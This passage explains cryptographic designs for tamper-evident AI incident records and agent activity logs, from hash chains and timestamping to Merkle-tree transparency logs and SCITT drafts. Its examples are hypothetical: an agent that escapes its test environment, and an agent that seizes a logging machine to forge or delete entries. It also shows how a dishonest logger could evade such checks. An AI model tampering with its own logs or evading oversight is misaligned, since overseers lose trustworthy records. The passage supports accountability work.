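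A developer with only four records could avoid most of these complications by signing a plain 128-byte list of c₁, c₂, c₃ and c₄. Readers would see the number of records at once, and the developer could open them in any order or skip one without releasing extra values. The developer could not block the check on record 4 by withholding c₃ and h₄, because readers would have c₄ from the start. For a small file, the list is probably the better choice. The chain makes more sense when the anchor has room for only one hash, when there are thousands of records, or when the developer has a good reason not to reveal their number.

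### One-way key chains

The developer can also encrypt all the records, publish them at the start, and release the keys one at a time. The natural way to generate the keys comes from *Password Authentication with Insecure Communication* (Lamport, 1981), which deals with users logging in over a line an eavesdropper can read.

Lamport wanted each user to have a series of a thousand passwords, each used only once. In one obvious arrangement, the user would send, in each session, the value the computer needed to check the next password. Lamport rejected this because a fault or an intruder could stop that value from arriving. The arrangement resembles the record chain, in which each release includes the next hash.

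His solution was to choose one secret x and apply a one-way function F to it repeatedly. The computer starts with the result of a thousand applications, F¹⁰⁰⁰(x). The user's first password is F⁹⁹⁹(x), the second is F⁹⁹⁸(x), and the last is x itself. The computer checks a password by applying F once and comparing the result with the previous password. If it has missed three passwords, it applies F four times. An eavesdropper who has heard every password so far would have to run F backwards to find the next one.

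TESLA, the broadcast protocol that Perrig and colleagues describe, uses the same kind of chain for keys. The sender uses each key to authenticate messages during a short interval and discloses it some intervals later. At the start, the sender signs the final value of the chain, K₀, and gives receivers the chain's length and the disclosure schedule. A receiver that misses several keys can compute them all from the next key that arrives.

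TESLA does not encrypt the messages, but a developer can use the keys for encryption. With the same four incident records, it would work like this:

1. The developer picks a random 32-byte key K₄ and computes K₃ = H(K₄), K₂ = H(K₃), K₁ = H(K₂) and K₀ = H(K₁).
2. It derives a separate working key from each, for example Wᵢ = H("encrypt" ‖ Kᵢ), and encrypts record i with Wᵢ.
3. In January it publishes all four encrypted records and signs a statement with K₀, the count and the schedule.
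4. On 1 February it releases K₁. Readers check that H(K₁) = K₀, derive W₁ and decrypt record 1.
5. On 1 April it releases K₂. Readers check that H(K₂) = K₁ and decrypt record 2. The developer releases K₃ and K₄ in the same way.

The separate working keys follow TESLA's design. Perrig and colleagues avoid using one key both to continue the chain and to protect messages, because using a key for two cryptographic purposes can create a weakness.

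The chain makes the order of release much stricter. If the developer withholds K₃ in June but releases K₄ in August, anyone can compute K₃ = H(K₄) and read the transcripts, so the developer cannot use the chain to publish its findings while keeping the transcripts secret. Readers who have only K₂ cannot compute K₃, so releasing an earlier record does not expose the later ones.

If the developer stops after K₂, readers can see two encrypted files they cannot open. They can count the files and measure their lengths, even if the January statement omitted the count, but they cannot tell whether the files contain reports or random bytes.

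Lamport needed only a hash function that nobody could reverse, because his attacker was an eavesdropper who had not made the chain. Here the developer makes the chain and may be dishonest. It could look for two values of K₄ that both lead to K₃, so the function must also be collision-resistant. SHA-256 meets both requirements.

Publishing everything at once has two disadvantages. If someone steals K₄ in March, they can compute every other key and read the whole file. And if the developer discovers in May that the transcripts identify a private individual, it cannot remove the name from copies that readers have already downloaded. It can only withhold K₃, which means withholding K₄ too, because K₃ can be computed from K₄. With the record chain, the unreleased records stay on the developer's computers, and the developer can skip one.

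### Why encrypted records still need hashes

The January statement described so far fixes only the keys, not the contents of the encrypted files, even though the developer has already published those files. Once K₃ is public, anyone can derive W₃ and encrypt a different set of transcripts with it. If readers download the files from the developer's website, the developer could replace the original file in June, just before releasing K₃, and the new file would decrypt without error.

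TESLA has a related limitation. A receiver can know that a message came from the right sender because it arrived before the sender disclosed the key, but the receiver cannot prove this to anyone else, since anyone could have produced the same authentication code after the disclosure.

If the January statement included a hash of each encrypted file, the developer could not later replace a file undetected. But the hash would fix only the encrypted bytes, and with many ciphers the same bytes can decrypt to two different texts under different keys. Modern encryption usually adds a tag that lets the recipient detect changes, but the standard security definitions do not guarantee that decryption with a different key will fail. *Blockcipher-Based Key Commitment for Nonce-Derived Schemes* (Kampanakis, Halevi and colleagues, 2025) explains that these definitions assume honest users choose the keys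 at random. With AES-GCM, a widely used cipher, someone who chooses the keys dishonestly can fairly easily make one ciphertext that passes the tag check under two keys and decrypts to a different text under each.

AES-GCM computes its tag from the 16-byte blocks of the ciphertext by an equation that is linear in each block. Someone who knows both keys can therefore use simple algebra to make the two tags equal, by choosing every block except one and solving for the remaining block.

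The developer would still have trouble making both texts look normal. Each byte of the ciphertext determines one byte in each text, so the developer can control only one of the texts at most positions. It might put a mild report in the first half of the file and a frank one in the second half, but each key would then produce half a report and half gibberish. Readers would notice this at once in a plain text file. However, some document formats let programs skip unused data, where a forger can hide the gibberish.

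If the developer releases K₃ itself, the key chain prevents this trick. Readers check that K₃ hashes to K₂ and derive W₃ by the published rule, so they will accept only one key. With the original ciphertext and any public starting value the cipher uses, this key gives only one text.

The danger arises when the developer releases a working key alone. It has reason to do so if a court has forbidden it to publish the transcripts, because K₄ would expose them, whereas W₄ decrypts only the findings. But readers who have only K₂ cannot check W₄ against the chain, so the developer could have prepared two versions of record 4 in January and could now release the key to whichever it prefers.

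Switching to another common cipher will probably not help. *The Landscape of Committing Authenticated Encryption*, by Bellare, Hoang and Wu, lists published attacks of this kind on GCM, ChaCha20/Poly1305, OCB, CCM, EAX and SIV. These ciphers lack key commitment, the property that nobody can feasibly find one ciphertext that is valid under two different keys. Some ciphers do have it, and Bozhko's *Properties of Authenticated Encryption with Associated Data (AEAD) Algorithms* gives Ascon as an example. A developer can also keep AES-GCM and add a short value that commits to the key, as Amazon's cloud encryption services have done since 2020. Bellare and colleagues recommend 128 bits of security for such commitments rather than 64, because an attacker can search for a second key offline, and a developer preparing an incident file could search for as long as it liked before publishing anything.

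A salted hash of each record is simpler and works with any cipher. In January the developer adds the salted hashes c₁, c₂, c₃ and c₄ to the signed statement and encrypts each salt together with its record. Anyone who decrypts record 4 also obtains salt₄ and can check that H(salt₄ ‖ record 4) = c₄. A second text obtained by decrypting with another key would fail this check, as would a text from a substituted file. The four hashes add only 128 bytes to the statement.

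However, the hashes also make it easier to skip a record. The developer can publish the findings and salt₄ as ordinary files without releasing any key, and readers can verify them against c₄ while the transcripts remain encrypted. A publisher that wants to promise strict order therefore has to do so in the January statement, for example by stating that a record counts as released only when its chain key is public. Readers could then see in August that K₄ was missing, even though the findings were genuine.

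## Hash chains that grow with events: linked timestamps

A hash chain built backwards needs a finished file, but an AI developer's log of its systems' activity keeps growing. The method for a growing log comes from *How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document* (Haber and Stornetta, 1991), which took the laboratory notebook as its model. A scientist who may have to prove the date of an idea writes in a notebook with numbered, sewn-in pages and leaves none blank, so that anyone can see if a page is missing. Haber and Stornetta wanted digital files to have the same property.

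A service that signs the hash of each document together with the date is reliable only if it is honest, because a client could persuade it to sign a false date. Haber and Stornetta therefore made each certificate depend on its neighbours. When a client submits a hash, the service returns a signed certificate that contains the time, the hash and details of the previous client's request, including the hash that client submitted. After the next request arrives, the service tells the earlier client the identity of the new one.

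Someone who doubts a document's date can ask the next client for their certificate, which should contain the document's hash, then ask the client after that, and so on. The service cannot backdate a document, because clients already hold the certificates from the earlier date and none of them contains the hash. It cannot postdate a document either, because the certificate would have to include a request that nobody has made yet. The service could cheat only by fabricating a run of certificates so long that even the most suspicious challenger would give up checking it.

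That fraud is much easier in a developer's own log, where the developer makes every request and there is no other client to ask. The chain therefore needs a witness outside the company. Bayer, Haber and Stornetta (1992), in *Improving the Efficiency and Reliability of Digital Time-Stamping*, suggested that the service print one hash a day in a newspaper advertisement. The hash would depend on all the day's requests, and libraries would keep the newspaper on microfilm. Surety, a company where Stornetta worked, turned this into a commercial service. Surety's *Our Technology* describes a weekly hash in *The New York Times* that lets a customer check a timestamp without relying on Surety.

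### A log with four entries

Bayer and colleagues recommend a simple chain where the exact order of entries matters. They imagine a company that chains its own accounting records and sends only the final value to an outside service. A developer could do the same with a log of its agents' activity. Suppose the log contains these entries from one afternoon:

| Entry | Time | Content |
|---|---|---|
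| 1 | 14:02 | A coding agent starts a test |
| 2 | 14:31 | The agent connects to a server outside the test environment |
| 3 | 14:52 | A monitor raises an alarm |
| 4 | 15:40 | Staff stop the agent |

The developer computes a salted commitment cᵢ to each entry as it writes it, then computes hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁ ‖ cᵢ). The chain starts from h₀, a public string of 32 zero bytes:

- h₁ = H(h₀ ‖ c₁)
- h₂ = H(h₁ ‖ c₂)
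- h₃ = H(h₂ ‖ c₃)
- h₄ = H(h₃ ‖ c₄)

The latest hash is the head of the chain. At 16:00 the developer anchors the head, h₄, together with the number of entries, four.

A month later, the developer wants the alarm to look faster and changes the time in entry 2 to 14:50. This changes c₂, and therefore h₂, h₃ and h₄, so the edited log no longer ends in the anchored hash. If the developer inserts an entry at 14:35 to claim that an engineer had already noticed the connection, every later hash changes too, including the head.

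The developer could look for a different set of entries whose chain also ends in h₄, but comparing the two chains from the end shows why this would fail. If their last steps hash different inputs to h₄, the developer has found a collision. If the inputs are the same, both chains have the same last commitment and the same previous hash, and the comparison moves back one step. It continues until it reaches a collision or the shorter chain runs out. If the shorter chain runs out, the longer one contains an input that hashes to 32 zero bytes, and nobody knows such an input. So h₄ fixes the commitments, their order and their number.

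To open entry 2 alone, the developer releases the entry, its salt, h₁, c₃ and c₄. The verifier computes c₂, then h₂, h₃ and h₄, and compares h₄ with the anchor. The salts keep the other three entries secret. The method becomes clumsy if a million entries lie between the opened one and the next anchor, because the developer must release 32 megabytes of commitments. Logs with a tree structure allow much shorter proofs.

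Like any dated commitment, the anchor shows only the latest time the log could have been written, so the developer could have composed all of it at 15:59. Haber and Stornetta address this by making the link part of the event itself. In their example, a telephone switch cannot process a call without linking information from the previous one. A developer could route an agent's actions through a gateway that adds an entry to the chain before it carries out each action.

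### Cut logs and rewritten logs

The first entries of a valid chain also form a valid chain, so a developer can hide later entries by leaving them out, which is called truncation. Suppose the developer releases only entries 1 and 2, presents h₂ as the head, and says that the logging system crashed at 14:32. A verifier who has seen no anchor starts from the zeros, computes h₁ and h₂, and cannot distinguish this log from one that really ended there. A chain built backwards would reveal the cut, because the last released record would contain the hash of a missing one, but each hash in a growing chain covers only the entries up to that point.

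A developer that also controls the verifier's copy of the head can rewrite the whole log. It can change entry 2, recompute the later hashes and replace the stored head. A laptop can do this for a million entries in a few seconds, since the chain involves no secret and each step is a single hash. The developer's verification software will then report that the log is intact.

A verifier who has h₄ from an outside anchor will reject the rewritten log because it ends in a different hash, and the cut log because it ends in h₂. The entry count shows how many entries are missing, which the head alone would not.

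The protection depends on how often the developer anchors. If it anchors only at midnight, it has nearly nine and a half hours after the connection at 14:31 to edit the afternoon's log. The developer can also remove entries from the end of the log by presenting an old anchor as the latest. For example, an anchor from 14:35 with h₂ and a count of two would make the shortened log look complete. Readers can detect this only if they can find the latest anchor themselves, so the developer should publish anchors on a fixed schedule to make any gap noticeable.

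Routine anchoring also prevents the publisher from choosing what to commit to after it knows which records are embarrassing. Haber and Stornetta describe a company that handles many documents a day, a few of which later prove incriminating. If the company timestamps every document when it creates it, it will be too late to alter the incriminating ones once it knows which they are. To save money, the company can put the hashes in a daily log and timestamp only the log. Anyone checking the log could also tell whether the company had destroyed a listed document. An AI developer that anchored its whole activity log would similarly have fixed the records of an incident before anyone recognised it as one. Anthropic's April hashes lacked this protection because Anthropic chose the documents after seeing what was in them.

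### Keys that change with every entry

Sometimes the threat comes from an intruder who takes over the logging machine. With AI agents, the intruder might be the agent whose actions the machine is recording. Schneier and Kelsey (1998), in *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines*, designed a log for a machine that can contact a trusted computer only occasionally. The two computers share a secret key A₀ at the start. For each entry j, the logging machine does the following:

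1. It derives an encryption key from Aⱼ and the type of entry, and encrypts the entry.
2. It extends a hash chain with the encrypted entry and the entry's type, which gives Yⱼ.
3. It computes an authentication code on Yⱼ, a short value that only someone with the key Aⱼ can produce.
4. It computes the next key, Aⱼ₊₁ = H(Aⱼ), and permanently erases Aⱼ.

An agent that seizes the machine after entry 500 finds only A₅₀₁. It would have to run the hash function backwards to get A₅₀₀, so it cannot read the earlier entries or forge replacements for them. If it deletes entries 481 to 500 and tries to continue the log from entry 480, it needs A₄₈₁, which is no longer on the machine. The trusted computer can still calculate that key from A₀ and will find that the codes do not match.

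Schneier and Kelsey deal with truncation by ending every log with a closing entry, after which the machine erases its last key. An intruder who cuts the log at entry 480 cannot write a valid closing entry there. The intruder can still delete the whole file, but the deletion will be noticeable because the trusted computer already has a record of the log. Cryptography cannot prevent the deletion, so Schneier and Kelsey point to write-once hardware such as a paper printout. They mention Cliff Stoll, who attached a printer to a networked computer for this purpose.

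From entry 501 on, the agent can write anything. Schneier and Kelsey add that a careful intruder might take over without leaving a trace in the log, then record a fake attack some hours later. Investigators who trusted the log would date the takeover too late and rely on entries that the intruder had written.

The scheme does not protect the log against its owner. A developer that runs the logging machine can copy A₀ before the machine erases it, calculate every later key, and produce a new log with valid codes and a valid hash chain. Kelsey acknowledged in a message that Travis H. quoted in *Interesting bit of a quote* (2006) that such logs work only if the machine is trustworthy when it writes them. Crosby and Wallach, in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, call the protection of entries made before a failure "forward integrity" and contrast it with the harder problem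 of strong insider attacks. They also note that nobody knows when a logger became dishonest.

As with TESLA, any outside reader who has the key to check a code can also forge one. Yavuz, Ning and Reiter object that such schemes are not publicly verifiable and depend on a trusted server. Kelsey credited Jason Holt with a version that uses digital signatures, which anybody can check. But an owner who secretly keeps the old signing keys can still rewrite the log.

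Schneier and Kelsey call their method strictly more powerful than periodically sending log entries to a timestamping server. They have a good case against an intruder. Their log keeps working if the intruder blocks the connection to the server, and its separate keys let a reader see some types of entry without seeing others. For public incident records, though, timestamping is more useful because an outside copy of the head also constrains the log's owner. A developer could reasonably use both, with evolving keys protecting the log from the developer's own agents between timestamps.

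### Where to put the anchor

A developer can use several services to anchor a head. A timestamp authority that follows RFC 3161, an internet standard, receives a hash and returns a signed token with the time. OpenTimestamps is free software that combines many people's hashes into one and records the result on the Bitcoin blockchain. A newspaper prints the head for anyone to read.

| Anchor | How finely it dates a head | What readers rely on | What outsiders see |
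|---|---|---|---|
| RFC 3161 authority | About a second | The authority's honesty and the secrecy of its key | Nothing, until the developer shows the token |
| OpenTimestamps | About ten minutes at best | The Bitcoin blockchain | A combined hash, from which nobody can recover the head |
| Newspaper | A day or a week | Printed copies in many libraries | The head itself |

The second row reflects the pace of Bitcoin, which adds a block of transactions about every ten minutes on average, according to *Time Traveling Simulators Using Blockchains and Their Applications* (2022). The developer also has to wait while OpenTimestamps combines the developer's hash with others.

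The last column matters most for truncation. An RFC 3161 token or an OpenTimestamps proof is a file that the developer keeps. It shows that a head existed by a certain time, but outsiders may not know that the file exists. The developer could therefore timestamp two logs every night, one frank and one mild, and later show only the mild log and its tokens. It could also hide its latest tokens and present a truncated log with an older token. Either log would pass the timestamp check.

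A printed head avoids this if the advertisement names the developer and appears on a known day each week. But a week gives the developer plenty of time to edit. It is probably best to publish the head and entry count every few minutes in a public place that others copy, and to timestamp the same values with an authority or on Bitcoin. Readers could then see from the public list which anchor is the latest, and the timestamps would date it without relying on the developer's clock. Readers should also compare their copies, since a developer could show different lists to different people.

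Haber and Stornetta say in *Cryptographically Secure Digital Time-Stamping to Support Trust Management* that their scheme depends on one-way hash functions and on the reliable availability of certain hash values. The need for availability is a good reason to use several anchors for records that may stay secret for ten years, since a timestamping company can close and a web page can disappear.

Other log owners can also serve as witnesses. In Schneier and Kelsey's scheme, machines exchange the latest values of their hash chains, and each records the other's value in its own log. If two rival AI developers did this every hour, neither could rewrite an old entry without contradicting a value in the other's log. A rival has little reason to help with a cover-up, but it would need to keep its own log intact and be willing to produce it.

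Haber and Stornetta also designed a scheme in which a public formula turns the hash into a list of k users, all of whom must sign it as witnesses, so the client cannot simply choose friends. If half of all users are corrupt, a client needs about 2ᵏ attempts to find a hash that selects only corrupt witnesses. Haber and Stornetta also expected that finding a plausible document with such a hash would be difficult. Salted commitments remove that obstacle, because a publisher can keep the same document and draw a new salt for each attempt. With twenty witnesses, this would take only about a million attempts, so a scheme for incident records would need closer to a hundred witnesses.

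### A commitment every 50 milliseconds

By April 2026, Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, had started a discussion on the forum LessWrong about how AI companies might use such logs. The discussion is on a page of short posts that begins with *Has anyone done a breakdown of the various state-level AI bills*. Adler asked how a company could prove that a trajectory, the record of an AI's inputs and actions, is real and complete. He suspected that a matching tamper-evident log might not be enough unless the company had announced the practice in advance and a third party had checked the logging system.

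Adler then suggested that companies might publish hashes of their internal trajectories in near real time. This would make a trajectory somewhat more credible if it later attracted suspicion, though critics could still accuse the company of having planted a false one in advance. He said he was not proposing this as such, partly because the hashes might reveal other information.

One commenter thought the published hashes would reveal only the number of trajectories, and said that a company could hide this by also publishing hashes of random strings. Another solution in the replies is for the company to publish one commitment every 50 milliseconds, whether or not anything has happened. In ChatGPT's one-paragraph description, the company would keep a private log and regularly publish a short, signed, opaque value that fixed the log's current state without revealing its size. After an incident,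 it could disclose an entry and prove that the entry was in the log and that the company had only ever added to the log. The proof would be zero-knowledge, meaning that it would reveal nothing else.

The commitments need little storage. At twenty a second and 32 bytes each, the 1,728,000 commitments made in a day take up about 55 megabytes, or 20 gigabytes over a year. A 64-byte signature on each would bring the daily total to about 166 megabytes, but the company could avoid most of that increase by signing them in batches.

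A company could build part of this with ordinary hashes. At each tick t it draws a new salt rₜ and publishes aₜ = H(rₜ ‖ h), where h is the current head of its private chain. Without a new salt, two identical values in a row would show that the log had not grown. Suppose entry i is the last one before tick t. To disclose it, the company releases the entry, its salt, the previous head hᵢ₋₁ and rₜ. The verifier needs no zero-knowledge proof and can compute cᵢ, then hᵢ, then H(rₜ ‖ hᵢ), and compare the result with the published aₜ.

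However, the check covers only one tick. Because the values are opaque, a dishonest company could keep two logs, commit to a frank one at odd-numbered ticks and a mild one at even-numbered ticks, and later open an entry from whichever it preferred. To rule this out, the company must prove that each state of the log extends the one before. Releasing the salts and all the commitments between the ticks would prove this, but it would also let readers count the entries. The company needs the zero-knowledge proof to show continuity while keeping the count secret.

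Nobody in the discussion worked out this part. The commenter wrote that ChatGPT thought it was doable, and the description does not specify a proof system or estimate how much computation it would need. The idea is plausible because general-purpose zero-knowledge proofs can in principle cover any computation of this kind. But a proof for a single day would have to cover 1,728,000 published values and the entries behind them, which would probably take far more computation than any other part of the scheme.

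The interval of 50 milliseconds also seems shorter than necessary. Even with a minute between commitments, a person would have very little time to notice an incident and edit the log before the next one. At that rate, a company would publish 1,440 commitments a day, about 46 kilobytes. A shorter interval might make sense if the company feared that a fast AI agent would tamper with the log. At either interval, the company still needs outsiders to copy the values promptly. On average, about 12,000 of the 50-millisecond commitments would appear between one Bitcoin block and the next.

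### Leaks and broken hash functions

Adler feared that competitors could use the hashes to track how much AI labour a company used over time. They could also compare busy and quiet hours. If activity fell whenever the staff went home, that would suggest that the AI systems still needed a lot of human involvement. He conceded that a company could probably hide these patterns, but he worried more generally that the hashes might reveal something nobody had anticipated.

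Publishing commitments on a fixed schedule hides both the total number of events and their daily pattern, because an idle Sunday produces as many commitments as a busy Monday. Dummy hashes do this only if the company adds enough of them to fill the quiet hours. If it published one dummy for every real hash, competitors could halve the counts and still see the pattern.

Adler also worried that the published hashes would become a valuable target if the hash function failed, though he wondered whether that scenario was too bad to be worth planning for. The danger to secrecy is limited because a 32-byte hash cannot contain a long transcript, so an attacker could at most test guesses. A secret 32-byte salt would make even that mostly ineffective. There are as many possible salts as hashes, so if the function behaves like a random one, about 63% of wrong guesses will produce the published hash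 with at least one salt. Even an attacker who could search all the salts could not tell the real transcript from most of the alternatives.

The company's ability to prove anything would suffer more, because binding depends on collision resistance. Both old and new commitments would be in doubt, a problem Haber and Stornetta consider particular to timestamping. Breaking the authentication on bank transfers, by contrast, doesn't invalidate transfers already completed.

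A publisher can keep its timestamps valid by renewing them before the old hash function fails. In 1991 Haber and Stornetta proposed timestamping the old certificate again with a new function. A year later Bayer and colleagues showed that this was a mistake, because if two documents have the same hash under the old function, the old certificate fits both, and a new timestamp on the certificate alone does not distinguish them. The new timestamp has to cover both the document and the certificate. For a private log, the company would rehash every record and salt with the new function, combine the results with the old anchors, and anchor the combination. Only the company can do this, because nobody else has the records.

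### The price of hiding volume

If a developer anchors a count of 57 entries and opens three, readers know that 54 remain closed. They can ask about the closed entries, and a regulator can demand them. If a company instead publishes 1,728,000 opaque values a day and opens three entries, readers can't tell how many entries the log contains. This protects the company from competitors but also hides how much it is withholding.

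Dummy hashes have the same drawback as blank records in a chain built in advance, because the company can claim that any unopened hash was a dummy. A rule could require the company to open every dummy after a year, which would leave only the real entries closed. But the rule would also reveal how many real entries the company made last year, so it suits a company that wants to hide only its current activity.

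Zero-knowledge proofs do not remove the conflict. A proof that the company never deleted anything from its log would not reveal how much the log contains, because the design is meant to keep that secret. The company could give the count in confidence to an auditor, who could then check how many entries the company had opened, but the public would have to trust the auditor.

Another compromise is to include the count n in each opaque value, as aₜ = H(rₜ ‖ h ‖ n). The count would stay secret until the company opened an entry to explain an incident. The company would then have to reveal how many entries the log contained when it computed that value, a number it fixed before it knew which entry it would need to show. Competitors would also learn this number.

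## Transparency logs: Certificate Transparency and draft standards for AI records

A developer that keeps a simple hash chain of a million entries may have to release 32 megabytes of commitments to open one of them. It also has to convince outsiders that everyone sees the same chain. Transparency logs address both problems. Engineers at Google designed them to expose forged website certificates, and several authors have since proposed similar logs for AI records.

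### Why certificates go into public logs

When a browser connects to a bank's website, the site presents a certificate, a signed statement that a particular public key belongs to the bank's domain name. A company called a certificate authority signs the certificate. Browsers trust many authorities, and almost any of them can sign a certificate for any domain, so one careless authority endangers every site.

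In 2011 intruders broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority, and issued themselves a certificate for Google's domains. Somebody then used it to intercept the traffic of users in Iran. Google found out partly because its Chrome browser had a built-in list of the keys that Google's sites used. Most companies had no such protection and could not have known that a certificate in their name existed.

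Certificate Transparency makes certificates public:

1. Before it issues a certificate, the authority sends the details to several logs, which companies such as Google and Cloudflare run.
2. Each log returns a signed timestamp, which is a promise to add the certificate to its public list, usually within 24 hours.
3. The authority puts the timestamps in the certificate.
4. The browser looks for timestamps from logs that its maker has approved, and refuses the certificate if there are too few.
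5. Domain owners, or monitoring services that they hire, search the logs for certificates that the owner never requested.

The system works because of the fourth step. Authorities log their certificates because nobody would buy one that browsers reject. Chrome requires logging for certificates issued since the end of April 2018. Apple followed later that year, and Firefox in 2025. An intruder can still trick an authority into signing a false certificate, but browsers will reject it unless it is logged, where the domain's owner can see it.

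### Proving that an entry is in the log

The logs store their entries in a Merkle tree, which the cryptographer Ralph Merkle devised in the 1970s. Instead of linking each entry to the one before, the log's operator hashes the entries in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, and continues until only one hash, the root, remains. Suppose a developer's log contains salted commitments to eight incident records, c₁ to c₈. The tree has four levels:

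- eight entry hashes, Lᵢ = H(0 ‖ cᵢ)
- four hashes of pairs, P₁₂ = H(1 ‖ L₁ ‖ L₂), and likewise P₃₄, P₅₆ and P₇₈
- two hashes of four entries each, Q₁₄ = H(1 ‖ P₁₂ ‖ P₃₄) and Q₅₈ = H(1 ‖ P₅₆ ‖ P₇₈)
- the root, R₈ = H(1 ‖ Q₁₄ ‖ Q₅₈)

The 0 and 1 are single bytes that mark whether the hashed data is an entry or a pair of hashes. Without them, a publisher could claim that L₁ ‖ L₂ was an entry in a shorter, four-entry log with the same root.

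The operator signs the root, the number of entries and the time. This signed root is the log's head. To open record 6, the developer releases the record, its salt and three hashes: L₅, P₇₈ and Q₁₄. These three hashes are the inclusion proof. The verifier works up the tree:

1. Compute c₆ = H(salt₆ ‖ record 6), then L₆ = H(0 ‖ c₆).
2. Compute P₅₆ = H(1 ‖ L₅ ‖ L₆).
3. Compute Q₅₈ = H(1 ‖ P₅₆ ‖ P₇₈).
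4. Compute H(1 ‖ Q₁₄ ‖ Q₅₈) and compare the result with the signed root.

If record 6 had been altered, the developer would need a collision at one of these steps to reach the same root. The other seven records stay secret because their commitments are salted, although the verifier learns the position of record 6 and the size of the log.

The proof for eight entries takes 96 bytes. Each doubling of the log adds only one hash, so a proof for a million entries (slightly fewer than 2²⁰) takes 20 hashes, or 640 bytes.

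### Proving that the log has only grown

An inclusion proof connects a record to one head. A verifier who saved an earlier head also needs to know that the developer has not changed the older entries since. The developer can show this with a consistency proof.

Suppose the log had six entries on Monday and eight on Friday. When the number of entries is not a power of two, the left side of the tree takes the largest power of two below it. Monday's root was therefore R₆ = H(1 ‖ Q₁₄ ‖ P₅₆). The consistency proof consists of Q₁₄, P₅₆ and P₇₈, and the verifier uses it twice:

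1. Compute H(1 ‖ Q₁₄ ‖ P₅₆) and compare it with Monday's root.
2. Compute Q₅₈ = H(1 ‖ P₅₆ ‖ P₇₈), then H(1 ‖ Q₁₄ ‖ Q₅₈), and compare the result with Friday's root.

Both calculations use the same Q₁₄ and P₅₆, which together fix the first six entries. If the developer had changed entry 2 on Wednesday, Friday's tree would contain a different Q₁₄, and no single value of Q₁₄ would pass both checks.

For a million entries, a consistency proof takes at most 21 hashes. If a developer supplied one with every new tree head, it could not alternate between a log that describes incidents frankly and one that describes them mildly, as it could by publishing opaque values every 50 milliseconds. The developer would not need a zero-knowledge proof, but only because it would publish the number of entries, which the participants in that discussion wanted to hide.

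### Split views

A dishonest operator can still sign two series of heads and show them to different audiences, which is called a split view. Suppose a developer keeps two logs with the same first six entries. In the regulator's copy, entry 7 is a report of an agent breaking into another company's server, but in the public's copy it is a report of a brief outage. Each copy is a proper append-only log, so its signatures and proofs are all valid.

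The regulator and a journalist can compare their signed heads to check whether the developer has shown them conflicting logs. If both heads cover eight entries but have different roots, the two signatures prove to anyone that the developer cheated. If the heads cover different numbers of entries, the regulator and journalist can ask the developer for a consistency proof between the two heads, which it cannot produce if the logs conflict.

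However, this works only if someone compares the heads. Browsers seldom do so for certificates, partly because asking a log about a certificate reveals which site the user visited. Readers of incident records have less need for privacy and fewer heads to compare, but a developer might still show the second log only to someone who has no contact with the other readers.

Independent witnesses automate the comparison. A witness keeps only the last head it signed. The developer sends each new head with a consistency proof from the previous one, and the witness signs the new head only if the proof is valid. Readers reject any head without enough of these signatures. An honest witness that has signed a head that includes one version of entry 7 will never sign a head that includes the other.

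The number of signatures that readers require determines how many dishonest witnesses a developer needs to get two conflicting heads accepted. Suppose there are seven witnesses and readers require five signatures. Two conflicting heads need ten signatures in total, so at least three witnesses must have signed both, and all three must be dishonest. If readers require four signatures, one dishonest witness is enough. If they require three, the developer can get each head signed by a different group of honest witnesses.

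Witnesses check only that new entries are added to the log without changing earlier ones. They do not read the entries, so they would co-sign a log of false reports.

### A flipped bit in 2021

In June 2021 Andrew Ayer, who runs a certificate monitoring service, reported an inconsistency in Yeti 2022, a log operated by the certificate authority DigiCert. Ayer's software downloads a log's entries and recomputes the root. For a head that covered more than 65 million entries, the result did not match the root that DigiCert had signed. A single bit had flipped in the hash of one entry, probably because of a hardware fault.

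DigiCert could not repair the log, so it stopped adding certificates to it. If the company corrected the hash, its new heads would be inconsistent with those it had already signed. If it kept the wrong hash, it would have to find an entry that produced it, which SHA-256 is designed to make infeasible.

Nobody had cheated, but deliberately changing one entry would have caused the same mismatch. It is impressive that an outsider could find one wrong bit among so many entries. The consequences show how poorly an append-only log tolerates honest mistakes.

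Ayer also had a business reason to read the whole log. A log of one developer's incidents might have no reader with a similar reason, although checking it would be easy. A laptop can recompute the root for a thousand salted commitments in a fraction of a second without the records.

### A general standard for signed statements

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes many of the internet's technical standards, has extended the design beyond certificates. Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues (2026), in *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains*, describe a general system known as SCITT, short for Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency, and Trust. The IETF published it in June 2026 as a Proposed Standard. Its examples come from software, where suppliers make statements such as test results and vulnerability reports, but the format can hold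 any kind of statement. For an incident record, the procedure would be as follows:

1. The developer signs a statement whose header names the issuer (the developer) and the subject (for example, an incident number). If the record is sensitive, the statement contains only its hash, which the developer should salt.
2. A transparency service checks the signature and applies its registration policy, a set of rules that it has to publish in the log itself.
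3. The service adds the statement to its log and returns a receipt, which is a signed inclusion proof.
4. A reader with the statement, the receipt and the service's public key can check them without contacting anyone.

The standard's sample receipt, for the last entry in a log of eight, contains three hashes, as in the example above. A receipt is stronger evidence than the timestamp in a certificate, because the timestamp is a promise that the log will add the certificate, whereas a SCITT service must register a statement before it releases the receipt.

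A developer could use the subject field to register its early warning, notification and final report under one incident number. Anyone with access to the service could then list all three, so the developer could not drop the early warning unnoticed. However, the issuer chooses the subject, so the registration policy should accept only incident numbers assigned by a regulator.

Birkholz and colleagues are less specific about split views. They require that everyone with access to a log see the same sequence of statements, but they make consistency proofs optional and do not specify how participants should alert each other to changes. An incident log built on the standard would need witnesses or an equivalent. Birkholz and colleagues also let a service whose signing key has been compromised roll its log back to a point before the compromise. That is reasonable after a theft, but a report registered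 between the compromise and the rollback would vanish from the log, so readers should keep their own copies of statements and receipts.

### Drafts for AI records

On 23 November 2026 the IETF's *Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency, and Trust (scitt)* page listed 39 related documents, and about half had AI or agents in the title. Nearly all were individual drafts, which anyone can submit and which expire after six months unless the author replaces them. The SCITT working group has not adopted the AI drafts, and they are not evidence that any developer keeps records this way. They are useful mainly because their authors had to decide what to record, who should hold it and what to hide.

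*Verifiable AI Governance and Data Privacy Records* (Reilly, 2026) proposes a register in which an organisation lists its AI systems and later events such as evaluations, incidents and suspensions. The draft, dated 16 August, is also an individual proposal. The register's entries form a hash chain. The operator must anchor the head daily and publish a new head immediately after an incident entry. Since each entry appears to show its type, readers would learn at once that an incident had occurred, but not what had happened.

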